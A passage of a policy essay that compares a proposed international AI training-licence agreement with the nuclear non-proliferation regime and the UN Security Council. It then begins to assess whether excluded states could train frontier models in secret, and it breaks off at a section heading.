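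Sagan concedes that nobody knows why Indira Gandhi approved India's 1974 nuclear test, because she never explained her reasons. *Examining contending explanatory models of nuclear proliferation*, a later reply to Sagan, compares several countries and concludes that security concerns lie behind the domestic politics and the norms. The treaty's two classes of state play little part in either explanation of the test.

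### "Nuclear apartheid" and the tests of 1998

The evidence is different for May 1998, when India tested five more devices. In *Against Nuclear Apartheid*, Jaswant Singh (1998), then a senior adviser to Prime Minister Atal Bihari Vajpayee, defended the tests. He complained about unequal protection as well as unequal rank. He said nuclear powers shielded everyone from Vancouver to Vladivostok, along with Japan, South Korea and Australasia, and left out only Africa and southern Asia. He called these different standards of security "a sort of international nuclear apartheid". He also asked why nuclear weapons would be dangerous in Indian hands if they made the five recognized nuclear states safer.

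Singh blames the treaty's 1995 extension for India's decision to test. He says India could have kept its nuclear option open without testing while the world had not formally accepted the five states' arsenals, but that making the treaty permanent legitimised those arsenals forever. A year later, a treaty banning nuclear tests opened for signature, but it could take effect only if India and 43 other countries joined. Singh calls this condition coercive and says India's options were shrinking.

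Singh's is the clearest statement by a senior figure that the treaty's inequality led a state to arm. But he had a stake in the matter, and much of his essay is about China's weapons and its help to Pakistan. He denies any domestic motive, arguing that one simple device would have been enough to win votes. The Arms Control Association's *Indian Ambitions and the Limits of American Influence* finds both a new consensus among Indian leaders that they needed the bomb for security and a public "thirst for international recognition". Strobe Talbott, who negotiated with Singh for the United States, also traces the tests to long-standing differences over the rules in *Engaging India*, published by Brookings.

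Some South Asians rejected Singh's case entirely. Himal Southasian's *India doomsday clock* argued that India was safer in 1998 than ten years earlier, partly because relations with China had improved. It dismissed the idea of an "anti-imperialist" bomb and accused India of following the nuclear states' example.

India could build a bomb before the treaty was extended in 1995, so the extension can't have caused that ability. India had exploded a device in 1974, and by the mid-1990s it had the materials and components for a moderate arsenal. As a non-member, it took on no new duty when the treaty was extended. The two-class system may have influenced when India tested openly, but India had acquired the ability to build a bomb for other reasons.

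### Pakistan, Israel and South Africa

Pakistan's motive is easier to identify. India defeated it in the 1971 war that created Bangladesh, and Pakistan's weapons programme was in its early stages when India exploded its device in 1974. From then on, Pakistan faced a hostile neighbour with a bigger army and a proven nuclear capability. It had enough reason to test its own bombs even without a grievance about the treaty, and did so about two weeks after India's tests in 1998.

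Israel began building its Dimona reactor in the late 1950s, about a decade before the treaty. Sagan cites Israel as one of the best examples of a state that sought the bomb to counter conventional armies. Israel has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, which suggests that it did not seek them for prestige.

South Africa built six bombs between 1980 and 1989. President F.W. de Klerk later explained that his predecessors had feared Soviet expansion and the Cuban troops who arrived in Angola from 1975, and could not count on outside help. If Soviet-backed forces attacked, the government planned to reveal the bombs, perhaps by testing one over the ocean, to shock the United States into intervening. It destroyed them and joined the treaty in 1991. De Klerk attributed the change to the ceasefire in Angola, Namibia's independence and the end of the Cold War. Ford thinks the white minority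 government also wanted to get rid of the weapons before it handed power to the African National Congress.

### The members that broke their promise

Iraq, Libya and North Korea pursued nuclear weapons as members of the treaty. Iran, also a member, hid nuclear work from inspectors, though it denies having sought a weapon.

Sagan considers Iraq one of the best examples of a state that wanted the bomb to coerce others. In 1991, after the Gulf War, investigators found that Iraq had a complete weapon design and about 36 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, more than the 25 kilograms the IAEA counts as enough for a bomb. Arms control experts later concluded that Iraq might have been less than a year from its first test.

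Libya's reasons for starting a nuclear weapons programme are less clear than its reasons for stopping in 2003. Ford attributes the decision to stop to sanctions and to Muammar Qaddafi's fear of ending up like Saddam Hussein. The IAEA had never detected the programme, so Libya's apparent good standing may have reassured other governments.

According to Ford, North Korea's programme began in the 1970s and never really stopped. The country joined the treaty in 1985, left in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Its membership still made the programme somewhat less secret, since IAEA inspectors were the first to reveal its plutonium extraction plant.

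Iran insists that its right to peaceful technology includes enriching uranium, a process that can produce fuel for reactors or material for bombs. Western governments have tried to restrict that right in Iran's case. Iran's public arguments are therefore mostly about unequal treatment, but its eight-year war with Iraq in the 1980s also gave it an ordinary security motive.

| State | Start of programme | Relation to the treaty | Likeliest motive | Role of unequal status |
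|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | Late 1950s, before the treaty | Never joined | Conventional threats from neighbours | None visible |
| India | Mid-1960s, before the treaty | Never joined | China and domestic politics in 1974; China, Pakistan and recognition in 1998 | Little in 1974; some in 1998 |
| Pakistan | Early 1970s | Never joined | India | Little |
| South Africa | 1970s | Joined in 1991, after disarming | Soviet and Cuban forces; isolation | None visible |
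| Iraq | 1970s | Member throughout | Power over its neighbours | Little |
| Libya | 1970s | Member from 1975 | Unclear | Possible |
| North Korea | 1970s | Member from 1985 to 2003 | Security, possibly coercion | Little |
| Iran | 1980s | Member throughout | Disputed | Prominent in its arguments; unclear as a motive |

Argentina and Brazil resented the treaty system and had the means to defy it. Both began programmes in the 1970s that could eventually have produced bombs. In 1990 they jointly announced that they would abandon these programmes, and they later joined the treaty they had criticised. The five nuclear states still had their privilege. In Ford's view, the difference was that the two countries' military governments had fallen and their rivalry had ended.

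### Comparing members with non-members

Six states, counting Israel, built the bomb in the 25 years before the treaty took effect. Four have done so in the 56 years since, and one of those gave it up. The treaty may deserve some of the credit for the slowdown, but other things also changed. Potter cites the political scientist Jacques Hymans, who objects that if the treaty were the main restraint, there should have been far more proliferation before it. Hymans thinks the treaty looks successful because "few state leaders have desired the things it prohibits".

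His point means that comparing members with non-members can make the treaty look effective even if it changes no country's behaviour. Suppose that 90 countries have no interest in the bomb and ten each have a 20% chance of pursuing it in a given year. If all 90 join the treaty, along with two of the ten, the average chance is about 0.4% among members and 20% among non-members. Joining then appears to cut the risk by a factor of 46.

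The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), which covers 1970 to 2000. They estimated each country's likelihood of ratifying the treaty in each year, then paired country-years (one country in one year) that were similar on this and other measures but differed in whether the country had joined. Bressler reports in a companion essay, *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, that they found a 1.14% annual probability of pursuing nuclear weapons for members and 6.65% for non-members, nearly six times as high.

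Bressler considers this the most credible estimate so far, but doubts that anyone can identify the treaty's true effect. Some countries joined because they never wanted the bomb, others wanted it but joined under pressure, and in others a new government regretted its predecessor's signature. All of them had reason to claim that they had never been interested, so researchers cannot reliably tell them apart from the data. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that a hidden difference between members and non-members would have to be quite large to reverse their finding.

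Of 13 other studies that Fuhrmann and Lupu counted, six found less proliferation among treaty members, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke found a slight restraining effect but thought the spread of civilian nuclear technology cancelled it out. Philipp Bleek found that members were as likely as non-members to start a weapons programme but less likely to finish it. Jeffrey Kaplow calls the regime a success in the subtitle of his 2022 book, *Signing Away the Bomb: The Surprising Success of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*.

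None of these comparisons isolates the effect of having two classes, because the treaty combines unequal status with inspections, civilian technology and assurance about neighbours. Fuhrmann and Lupu's result suggests that the whole package reduced proliferation despite any resentment it caused, but resentment may still have made the reduction smaller. To measure that effect, researchers would need a comparable treaty that treated all states equally, and none existed in those years.

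### Resistance to tighter rules

The evidence that inequality weakened cooperation is better. After the discoveries in Iraq, the IAEA developed the Additional Protocol, a stronger inspection agreement that helps it look for undeclared sites. Some exporting countries wanted to sell nuclear equipment only to states that had accepted the protocol, and to limit the spread of enrichment plants. Potter reports that Egypt, South Africa and other members of the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, saw these measures as an attack on their right to peaceful technology. They had already renounced nuclear weapons, and states that still had them were now asking for further concessions.

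An exception for India made this worse. In 2008 the main nuclear exporters agreed to let India buy civilian nuclear technology, although it had never joined the treaty and had tested bombs. Diplomats from several countries that had joined fairly recently told Potter privately that their governments would have hesitated to join if they had foreseen the exception. They objected to rewarding a country that had defied the treaty, which could also have happened if the treaty had only one class of member.

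Resentful governments slowed improvements to the nonproliferation system but did not bring it down. By 2021, 133 countries had concluded an Additional Protocol. In Brookings' *Experts assess the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*, former American official Robert Einhorn credits the treaty with inspections, export controls, a powerful norm and the threat of sanctions.

### Would disarmament by the leaders have helped?

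Many non-nuclear states say they would do more against proliferation if the nuclear states kept their promise to pursue disarmament. Jeffrey Knopf and other scholars call this the linkage argument. Progress on disarmament might lead other governments to reciprocate, or make it easier for them to persuade their parliaments to accept inspections. A bomb might also confer less status if the great powers visibly valued their arsenals less.

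Scheinman (2021) describes the treaty's members as split into rigid camps, with some governments seeing slow disarmament as bad faith and others as a result of relations between the major powers. Under Sagan's security model, the disarmament commitment in Article VI hardly matters to proliferation, because fewer American warheads would not make India safer from China.

The end of the Cold War provided a rough test of whether disarmament by the nuclear powers discourages proliferation. By 2010 the United States had cut its arsenal by 84% from its 1967 peak. While the great powers were making their steepest cuts, South Africa disarmed and Argentina and Brazil joined the treaty, but India and Pakistan tested bombs and North Korea withdrew from the treaty. Local threats explain these decisions better than the number of American warheads does. Disarmament could still affect smaller matters, such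 as votes for stricter inspections, but Potter thinks even meaningful disarmament might not have softened the Non-Aligned Movement's position.

Disarmament could also encourage proliferation. American nuclear weapons protect allies such as Japan and South Korea, and Ford warns that very deep cuts might lead one of them to build its own. Sagan also sees a conflict between reassuring allies and strengthening the norm against nuclear weapons. Potter cites research by Etel Solingen that casts doubt on how far American guarantees explain Japan's restraint, so the size of this risk is uncertain too.

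### The treaty as a deal between rivals

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman offer a less idealistic account in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015). In their mathematical model, as Bressler summarises it, the United States and the Soviet Union colluded to keep the bomb from spreading and restrained their own allies. The superpowers were enemies, but both would have lost influence in a world with many nuclear states. China's 1964 test surprised them both and helped bring them together.

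American behaviour fits this account. Ford says that Washington used pressure and security guarantees to help end weapons efforts in Sweden, Taiwan and South Korea. If the treaty worked mainly through such enforcement, its legitimacy among excluded states mattered less than critics suppose, because each patron could make its clients comply. But this account less easily explains why the treaty outlasted the Soviet Union. Bressler points out that France, China, Argentina and Brazil all joined after the Cold War, and that the members made the treaty permanent in 1995 with no second superpower to enforce it.

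For AI, the collusion model implies that an agreement between the United States and China could hold for a time without much consent from other states, as long as each stopped its own partners from training frontier models. The United States, for example, would have to stop Britain, France and South Korea.

### Why the 2026 review conference failed

Members review the treaty about every five years. In May 2026 they failed to agree on a final document for the third conference in a row, and the conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, called this "disastrous for this regime". The details in Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) show that the failure was not a revolt by the states without nuclear weapons, though it looks like one at first.

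Viet withdrew the draft because he saw no consensus. He said several sections caused difficulties, but a very important one was a sentence in paragraph 15 barring Iran from ever seeking, developing or acquiring nuclear weapons. Diplomats at the conference said the American delegation insisted on keeping it. Iran rejected it and objected to the removal of an earlier passage condemning American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites.

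The two previous conferences also broke down over regional disputes. In 2015 the United States blocked agreement over a proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. In 2022 Russia blocked agreement over mentions of its occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power plant. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, concludes that such conferences should not focus on regional issues. Recognized nuclear-weapon states blocked agreement in both 2015 and 2022, and one such state was a party to the main dispute in 2026.

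Six months later, Khotcholava's *The fault lines that persist six months on* (2026) still found the older divisions over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful technology. A failed conference leaves the treaty's legal duties in force, but its members lose a chance to strengthen them. Arms Control Today's *Out of the Ashes* (2026) warns that the review process is becoming irrelevant.

The attacks on Iran may do the treaty more damage than the missing document. A recognised nuclear state and a state that had never joined the treaty attacked sites that were under IAEA inspection. The agency's Board had found Iran in breach in June 2025, but other states could still see that accepting inspectors had not protected it from attack. The strikes also made inspection harder. The IAEA says it no longer has continuous knowledge of Iran's enriched uranium, while Iran says the war made inspections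 impossible, as reported by Arete News in *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026). The AI treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would permit strikes on data centres as a last resort, which could likewise hinder inspection if the target then expelled the inspectors.

### A rival treaty with one class of member

Many excluded states have organised their dissent through another treaty, the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which took effect in 2021. It bans the weapons for every member, with no privileged class. By December 2026 it had 101 signatories and full members, according to *Exciting conclusion to the Nuclear Ban Treaty review* (Parke, 2026). Melissa Parke heads the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, which promotes the treaty.

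The nuclear ban treaty's first review conference ended on 4 December with a consensus agreement, which members of the older Non-Proliferation Treaty had failed to reach in May. Governments adopted nine decisions and a declaration, in which they attacked the "fallacy" of nuclear deterrence and expressed alarm at the modernisation of arsenals, according to *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026). Agreement was easier because the states with the most to lose were absent. None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined the ban treaty, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban faces first test of progress amid rising risks* (2026).

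The ban treaty is good evidence that unequal status still causes widespread resentment after half a century. Most resentful governments responded by strengthening their own promise not to build the bomb and asking the nuclear states to make the same promise. North Korea remains the only state to have announced its withdrawal from the older treaty.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

An AI agreement could easily include a cut-off date like the treaty's. Suppose it licensed only states whose developers had trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP before 1 January 2027. A country that reached this level in 2029 would be in India's position, with the capability but no lawful way to gain the status that goes with it. India never joined the treaty, and nuclear exporters later made an exception for it that annoyed treaty members. A rule that let new states qualify would avoid this particular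 problem.

The low rate of cheating among members of the nuclear treaty may be a poor guide to compliance with an AI agreement. Most countries lost little by giving up the bomb, because they did not want it and could not sell it. Japan and South Korea grew rich without one. Frontier models earn money and may raise productivity across an economy, so a government might want to train them even if it had no enemies and no interest in prestige. Bressler's reluctant joiners, who wanted the bomb and signed under pressure, were probably a minority of the nuclear treaty's members. Such reluctant members could be much more common in an AI agreement.

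Article II of the nuclear treaty also bans a specific weapon for non-nuclear members. These states can run reactors without having a bomb, although the dispute over Iranian enrichment shows that the line between civilian and military use is imperfect. Governments have not agreed on a comparable AI weapon to give up. One model may help design both medicines and cyberattacks, so a limit on training compute, measured in FLOP, would forbid useful models along with dangerous ones.

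AI models are also easier to copy than nuclear weapons. A state that stole a bomb design in 1975 still needed kilograms of plutonium or enriched uranium, which took years to produce and which inspectors could look for, while a state that stole a model's weights could run them as soon as it had enough chips. Easy copying makes proliferation harder to stop, whether or not a state could hide its own training, but it also makes benefits easier to share. The nuclear states had no safe version of the bomb to give everyone, whereas licensed developers could offer excluded states access to a frontier model within days of releasing it.

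The norm against nuclear weapons developed after they had destroyed two cities. Training a frontier model carries no such stigma, and several governments treat a national model as a sign of modernity. In Sagan's norms model, prestige would therefore push states towards frontier training, at least until an accident changed its reputation.

Singh's complaint about protection may be the most useful part of the Indian case for designers of an AI agreement. Japan could accept second-class nuclear status more easily than India partly because it had an American guarantee. A state excluded from AI training would need to believe that a licensed state would keep supplying it with models and defend it against attacks that used such models. Washington gave its allies a reason to doubt such a promise when it cut off foreign users in June 2026.

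## What the Security Council's permanent members show about lasting privilege

The United States, Russia, China, Britain and France are the only states that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty allows to have nuclear weapons, and they also hold the five permanent seats on the UN Security Council. The Council can impose sanctions and authorise war, and its decisions bind all 193 UN members, but any of the five can veto them. The founders of an AI agreement that licensed a few states would hope that the privilege lasted and that all other states obeyed the rules. The Council's eighty-year history suggests that keeping the privilege is easier than getting other states to obey.

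### The bargain of 1945

Delegates from about 50 countries met in San Francisco in April 1945 to settle the UN Charter. The great powers had already drafted most of it and agreed among themselves on a veto. According to *The San Francisco Conference and the Evitable UN Vetoes* (James, 2023), the smaller states objected that permanent seats and vetoes contradicted the "sovereign equality" that wartime declarations had promised. Herbert Evatt of Australia suggested requiring three vetoes instead of one to defeat a motion. He objected to "a veto on a talking match" but could accept one over military action, because the big powers would do most of the fighting.

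In May the smaller states sent the great powers 23 questions. They asked, among other things, who would decide whether a matter was procedural, since the veto would not apply to procedure. The great powers replied that they could veto that decision too. The questions also exposed a disagreement among the great powers, because the Soviet government wanted a veto even over which disputes the Council could discuss. Stalin dropped this demand after an American envoy raised it with him in Moscow.

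The great powers told the other states that without the veto there would be no United Nations. Tom Connally, a US senator, ripped up a copy of the draft charter in front of the delegates. He said they could go home and report that they had defeated the veto, but they would also have to report, "We tore up the charter!" He also said that the United States could make an alliance with Britain and the Soviet Union instead. The threat was credible because the US Senate had kept the country out of the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, and President Truman believed the Senate would reject a charter without a veto.

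A committee approved the veto by 30 votes to two, with 15 abstentions. Only Colombia and Cuba voted against it, but more than a third of the delegations withheld their support. In return, the smaller states got several limits on the privilege:

- No permanent member could veto a discussion.
- A state involved in a dispute had to abstain when the Council voted on settling it peacefully, though not when it voted on sanctions or force.
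- Other states would fill six of the Council's 11 seats, for two years at a time.

Many had also hoped to improve the Charter later. According to Time's *This Is It*, the best they could get was a promise of a possible future convention, with no fixed date and under rules that protected the big powers.

It is hard to tell whether the smaller states thought this arrangement was right or merely better than nothing. The political scientist Ian Hurd cites the conference as evidence that belief in an institution's legitimacy affects what states do. Wong (2008), reviewing Hurd's book *After Anarchy*, replies that the smaller states may simply have wanted some kind of international body after a world war.

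The great powers' threat worked because they could have managed without the other states. Washington and Beijing could make much the same threat as Connally did if few other countries were close to the AI frontier. If many were close, the United States would have a weaker position in AI talks, since an alliance with China would not stop a dangerous training run in a third country.

### How the privilege protects itself

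Three articles of the UN Charter keep the five permanent members in place. Article 23 lists them by name. Under Article 27, any decision that is not procedural needs the "concurring votes" of all five as well as a minimum number of votes overall. Under Article 108, two-thirds of the UN's members must vote for an amendment and two-thirds must then ratify it, including all five permanent members, so Britain could block an amendment removing its veto even if the other 192 countries supported it.

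The five permanent members cannot veto a decision to hold the convention promised in 1945, but any change it proposed would still need ratification by all five. The UN planned the convention for 1955 but never held it.

Article 23 of the UN Charter still names the Republic of China and the Soviet Union as permanent members. The People's Republic took over the Chinese seat in 1971 after a vote in the General Assembly, where every member has one vote. Russia took over the Soviet seat when the Soviet Union collapsed. Van der Merwe and Hadshar's *Research note on the UN Charter* counts these among three major changes that states made without an amendment. The third is that abstentions no longer count as vetoes, even though an abstaining member has not literally concurred. States have reinterpreted the rules and replaced the government in a seat, but they have never removed any of the five permanent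 seats or added a sixth.

### One enlargement in eighty years

The Charter has had only five amendments, all between 1965 and 1973, to make room for the many members that joined after decolonisation. The most important took effect in 1965 and added four elected seats to the Council, for a total of 15. When the General Assembly voted on it in 1963, France and the Soviet Union opposed it, and Britain and the United States abstained. All five permanent members still ratified it within two years, giving way to a large majority on a change that did not affect their vetoes.

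The enlargement gave the elected members slightly more power. Before 1965 a decision needed seven votes, so the six elected members could not pass anything by themselves. It now needs nine, so the ten elected members could pass a resolution if all five permanent members abstained. But as the UN kept growing, an elected seat became as hard to get as before:

| Date | UN members | Elected seats | Other members competing for each elected seat |
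|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 51 | 6 | 8 |
| 1965, before enlargement | 117 | 6 | 19 |
| 1965, after enlargement | 117 | 10 | 11 |
| 2026 | 193 | 10 | 19 |

In 2005 three groups of states proposed rival plans for a second enlargement:

- Brazil, Germany, India and Japan, known as the G4, wanted 25 seats, including six new permanent ones. The new permanent members would not use a veto for at least 15 years.
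- The African Union wanted 26 seats and an immediate veto for new permanent members.
- A group that included Italy, Pakistan, Mexico and South Korea wanted 25 seats but no new permanent members.

None of these plans came to a vote. Binder and Heupel's *Rising Powers, UN Security Council Reform, and the Failure of Rhetorical Coercion* examines why the G4's arguments persuaded neither the five permanent members nor the wider membership. The veto was only one obstacle, as the excluded states also could not agree on whom to promote. Pakistan opposed a permanent seat for India, and Italy opposed one for Germany.

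Formal negotiations on Security Council reform began in 2009. In September 2024, world leaders promised in the Pact for the Future to enlarge the Council and give priority to Africa, which has no permanent seat. As of late 2026, the Council still has 15 members, and governments disagree about who should get new seats and whether those seats should come with a veto. Brookings' *Instrument of order* notes that even some supporters of adding permanent members accept that doing so would probably make agreement harder.

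Excluded states could divide in the same way over an AI agreement. South Korea, France and India might all call the list of licensed states unfair, but each would want the next licence for itself, and Pakistan might prefer the old list to one that included India.

### What states say about the Council

Binder and Heupel (2015), in *The Legitimacy of the UN Security Council*, measured the resentment by coding speeches from the General Assembly's annual debates of a report on the Council's work. They used every third debate from 1991 to 2009, seven in all, in which 117 states spoke at least once. They recorded each judgement of the Council as positive or negative and sorted it by subject, counting a point only once if a speaker repeated it within a debate.

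Of the 1,531 judgements, 73% were negative. Of the complaints, 65% were about procedure, 24% were about the Council's performance, and 11% alleged that it had exceeded its legal powers. Zimbabwe called the Council's unequal design "global apartheid". The positive share rose from 22% in 1991 to 36% in 2003, then fell to 19% in 2006, so opinion did not move steadily toward either rejection or acceptance.

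The totals for individual subjects show which complaints the Council managed to soften:

| Subject | Positive | Negative | Positive share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 159 | 229 | 41% |
| Fulfilling its mandate | 129 | 209 | 38% |
| Accountability to other states | 73 | 175 | 29% |
| Participation in decisions | 14 | 212 | 6% |
| Dominance by the great powers | 6 | 115 | 5% |

During these years the Council became somewhat more open, for example by having its president brief other states after closed meetings. Governments gave it credit for that, but almost none praised its distribution of power. Greater openness could probably win an AI licensing body some approval too, without ending complaints about who held the licences.

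Speeches are imperfect evidence of what governments believe, because diplomats may exaggerate and a debate on an annual report invites criticism. Binder and Heupel found that dictatorships complained about undemocratic procedures even more than democracies did, probably because they wanted more influence. States with a seat at the time, including elected members, were less critical than the rest. Rotating seats may therefore earn some goodwill, although we can't tell from this comparison whether serving on the Council changed anyone's mind.

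### Vetoes and inaction

The veto has also often stopped the Council from doing its job. James cites the legal scholar Jennifer Trahan, who blames vetoes, or the threat of them, for much of the Council's failure to respond to mass atrocities, including those in Rwanda, Darfur, Syria and Myanmar. In 2022 Russia vetoed a resolution on its own invasion of Ukraine.

Defenders of the veto can answer that inaction is sometimes better, since a Council order to fight the Soviet Union might have started a third world war. The League of Nations, which gave nearly every member a veto, was even less able to act, and it lost Japan, Germany and Italy in the 1930s. The five permanent members have all stayed in the UN, partly because it cannot force them to act against interests they consider vital.

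The effect of a veto depends on what happens when members cannot agree. In the Security Council, a veto usually allows a war or an atrocity to continue. In an AI agreement, a veto would block a large training run if the run needed permission, but would protect it, however dangerous it looked, if training could go ahead until members ordered a halt. The American and Chinese vetoes in the treaty by Scher and colleagues would mostly block training. If emergency halts followed the Council's voting rule, however, each licensed state could shield its own laboratories.

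### Why governments still use it

Governments still seek the Council's approval, which may seem strange if most of them think it is unfair and often ineffective. The Council has few means of its own to make them comply. It depends on member states to carry out sanctions and supply peacekeepers, as Binder and Heupel point out in later work.

Hurd's *The Strategic Use of Liberal Internationalism* (2005) attributes the Security Council's influence to governments' belief that it is legitimate. Governments that believe this tend to comply, and those that don't can still use the Council to influence the ones that do. This makes the Council's approval a valuable symbol, like the blue helmets of UN peacekeepers. Hurd's 2002 article, *Legitimacy, Power, and the Symbolic Life of the UN Security Council*, describes how states compete for such symbols by seeking seats, peacekeeping missions and a place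 for their concerns on the agenda. In 2002 and 2003 the United States tried hard to win the Council's support for invading Iraq because it expected a war without that support to cost more.

Erik Voeten, another political scientist, explains the same behaviour without assuming that anyone thinks the Council is fair. He describes the Council as an "elite pact", an understanding among powerful states about which uses of force they will tolerate. In his account, governments want political reassurance from it rather than a just verdict. Other states learned that neither Moscow nor Beijing would resist a war against Iraq when the Council authorised one in 1990. The lack of authorisation in 2003 showed them that the United States was going beyond what other major powers would accept.

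Binder and Heupel think their results count against both explanations. Hurd's explanation requires more belief in the Council than the speeches show. Voeten's fits poorly with the finding that only three of the 1,123 complaints concerned the Council's failure to restrain great powers, and that no state praised it for restraining them. The objection to Voeten is weaker, because a government could rely on the Council's signals in a crisis and still have no reason to mention them in a debate about an annual report.

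The two explanations have different implications for the design of an AI agreement. If Hurd is right, resentment would gradually weaken a licensing body by making its approval mean less. If Voeten is right, excluded states might go along with an unfair body as long as its decisions showed them what the strongest powers had jointly agreed to enforce. That would favour a small group containing both the United States and China. The case for a coalition of democracies would be much weaker, because Indonesia could not learn from its decisions what China would tolerate.

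### When resentment turned into defiance

The sanctions on Libya are the best example of states openly defying the Council over a question of fairness. The Council imposed them in 1992 to make Libya hand over suspects in the bombing of an American airliner over Scotland. Libya, a dictatorship, presented itself as a defender of international law, arguing that the suspects were entitled to the presumption of innocence and offering a trial in a neutral country. In June 1998 the Organisation of African Unity, which represented nearly all African states, resolved to stop observing the sanctions from September unless the United States and Britain accepted such a trial. In August the two countries agreed to a trial in the Netherlands under Scottish law, a compromise they had earlier rejected.

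Hurd concludes that the two governments feared for the Council's authority if more states broke ranks. Wong is not convinced, because economic sanctions tend to weaken with time anyway. The timing favours Hurd's explanation, but it is not enough to distinguish a loss of legitimacy from fatigue with the sanctions.

The African states objected to Libya's treatment, not to permanent seats, but the veto helped turn their objection into defiance. The sanctions had no end date, so lifting them required a new resolution, which Washington or London could block. Unable to end the sanctions by voting, the African states threatened to ignore them. An AI ban without an end date would create the same problem if one licensed state could keep it in force.

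Indonesia is the only state to have announced that it was leaving the UN, in 1965, in protest at Malaysia's election to the Council. It returned the next year. Governments that denounce the Council still campaign for elected seats. Some of the most damaging breaches came from permanent members, above all the American-led invasion of Iraq and the Russian invasion of Ukraine.

The Council has even set rules on dangerous technology for all states. Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, ordered them to pass laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other private groups. Some governments objected to 15 states legislating for the world, but nearly all states have since reported on their efforts to comply. These reports do not prove that states enforce their laws, but they do suggest that open defiance has been rare.

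This record does not show that states will obey every unequal body. The Council seldom asks much of most governments, and few of them wanted to arm terrorists anyway. A state that left the UN would also lose its vote in the General Assembly and its place in many other discussions.

### Where the comparison breaks down

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain were already powerful when they joined the Council. They had led the winning side in a world war, and the UN could not have existed without them. France and China were weaker and owed their seats partly to patrons. Britain wanted France as a counterweight in Europe, and the United States wanted China as one in Asia. President Roosevelt also suggested Brazil for a time as a sixth permanent member. Van der Merwe and Hadshar consider some kind of veto close to inevitable but the inclusion of France highly contingent. The founders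 of an AI agreement might also add one or two allies to the states they need, and those allies could keep their privileges for generations.

The UN Charter does not stop states without permanent seats from growing stronger. Germany and Japan became rich, and India built nuclear weapons. Lacking a permanent seat reduces a state's influence and prestige, whereas exclusion from frontier training would deny it the capability itself. Governments might therefore reject a training limit within ten years, even though they have tolerated the Council for eighty.

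Power has shifted since the permanent members were chosen. Germany now has a larger economy than Britain, France or Russia, and India has more people than any of the five. But *Variable Multipolarity and U.N. Security Council Reform* (2012) argues that the five's combined resources, relative to the rest of the world, had not changed significantly since the UN's founding. China's rise can offset Britain's decline in such a total. The members of a list can therefore remain strong as a group, and able to defend their status, long after some of them would no longer qualify on their own.

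### A licence list in 2046

AI has changed faster than the balance of power among states. OpenAI was founded in 2015, Anthropic in 2021 and DeepSeek in 2023, so a list of licensed companies written in 2006 would have missed all three. A list of states would have held up better, but it too would be out of date. In June 2006 the world's ten fastest supercomputers were in the United States, France, Germany and Japan, so an agreement that licensed those four countries would have left out China.

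Suppose that in 2026 governments licensed only the United States, China and Britain to train frontier models, and the ban on everyone else worked. In 2046 the list would still look accurate, because the ban would have kept others from catching up. India can cite its growth since 1945 to support its claim to a permanent Council seat, but it would have no frontier models to cite for an AI licence, having never been allowed to train any. The licensed states would meanwhile have had twenty years to build industries and armed forces around models that nobody else could make.

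If the ban worked badly, the list of licensed states would become outdated, as the Council's permanent membership has. Cheaper chips and better algorithms might let a dozen countries train models far beyond those of 2026, and perhaps some beyond Britain's. The agreement would then restrain the states that still obeyed it but miss some of the most capable developers. The licensed states would have to admit the newcomers or try to punish them, and Britain would have good reason to oppose any new licensing test it might fail.

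The founders could avoid some of this by licensing whoever met a published standard and reviewing the list regularly, as the IAEA does with its designated board seats. They would also have to decide who could change the standard. If every licensed state had to ratify a change, as every permanent member must under Article 108, any one of the three could keep the 2026 list in force in 2046.

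## Could excluded states train frontier models in secret?

A limit on frontier training works only if the excluded states keep to it. A state could break the limit openly or through a covert programme, meaning frontier training hidden from other states or from inspectors. In 2026 few excluded states could run a covert programme, mainly because they could not get enough chips. But that obstacle shrinks every year as developers find ways to reach the same capability with less compute.

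### What a covert programme would need

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, estimates that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips. At the 2025 price of Nvidia's H100, that many chips would cost roughly $300 million or $3 billion. Ten thousand H100s draw about 10 megawatts. At the speeds Scher and colleagues assume, 10,000 of them would take about four months to reach 10²⁶ FLOP and more than three years to reach 10²⁷. A cluster of 100,000 could reach 10²⁷ in four months.

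The programme would also need people who had trained large models before. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. DeepSeek's paper on its V3 model lists 199 contributors. Methods are easier to get, because developers publish many of them and the rest are hard to keep secret. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests that a group relying on open research might be only several months behind the frontier.

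The hardest part of training a frontier model in secret would be getting the chips. TSMC makes most advanced chips, only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, conclude that nobody could currently build a secret factory for frontier chips. An excluded state would therefore depend on chips it had bought before the agreement or could smuggle in later.

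South Korea is probably the best placed of the states an agreement might exclude. It has two of the three memory makers, one of the few companies that can make advanced processors, and developers who already release notable models. France, Britain, Canada and Japan have money and researchers but would need foreign chips. The Gulf states have money and energy. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) ranks the United Arab Emirates and the United States as the most competitive places to build data centres, in a model where the speed of getting a site running matters most.

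A state does not necessarily control the data centres on its territory. Weijers, Veld and Baker examined 775 data centre projects outside the United States and found that American companies operate 48% of them by investment value. A government could seize such a site, but the operator would notice, so the programme would not stay secret for long. Most other states lack both the researchers and the chips.

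### Looking for hidden data centres

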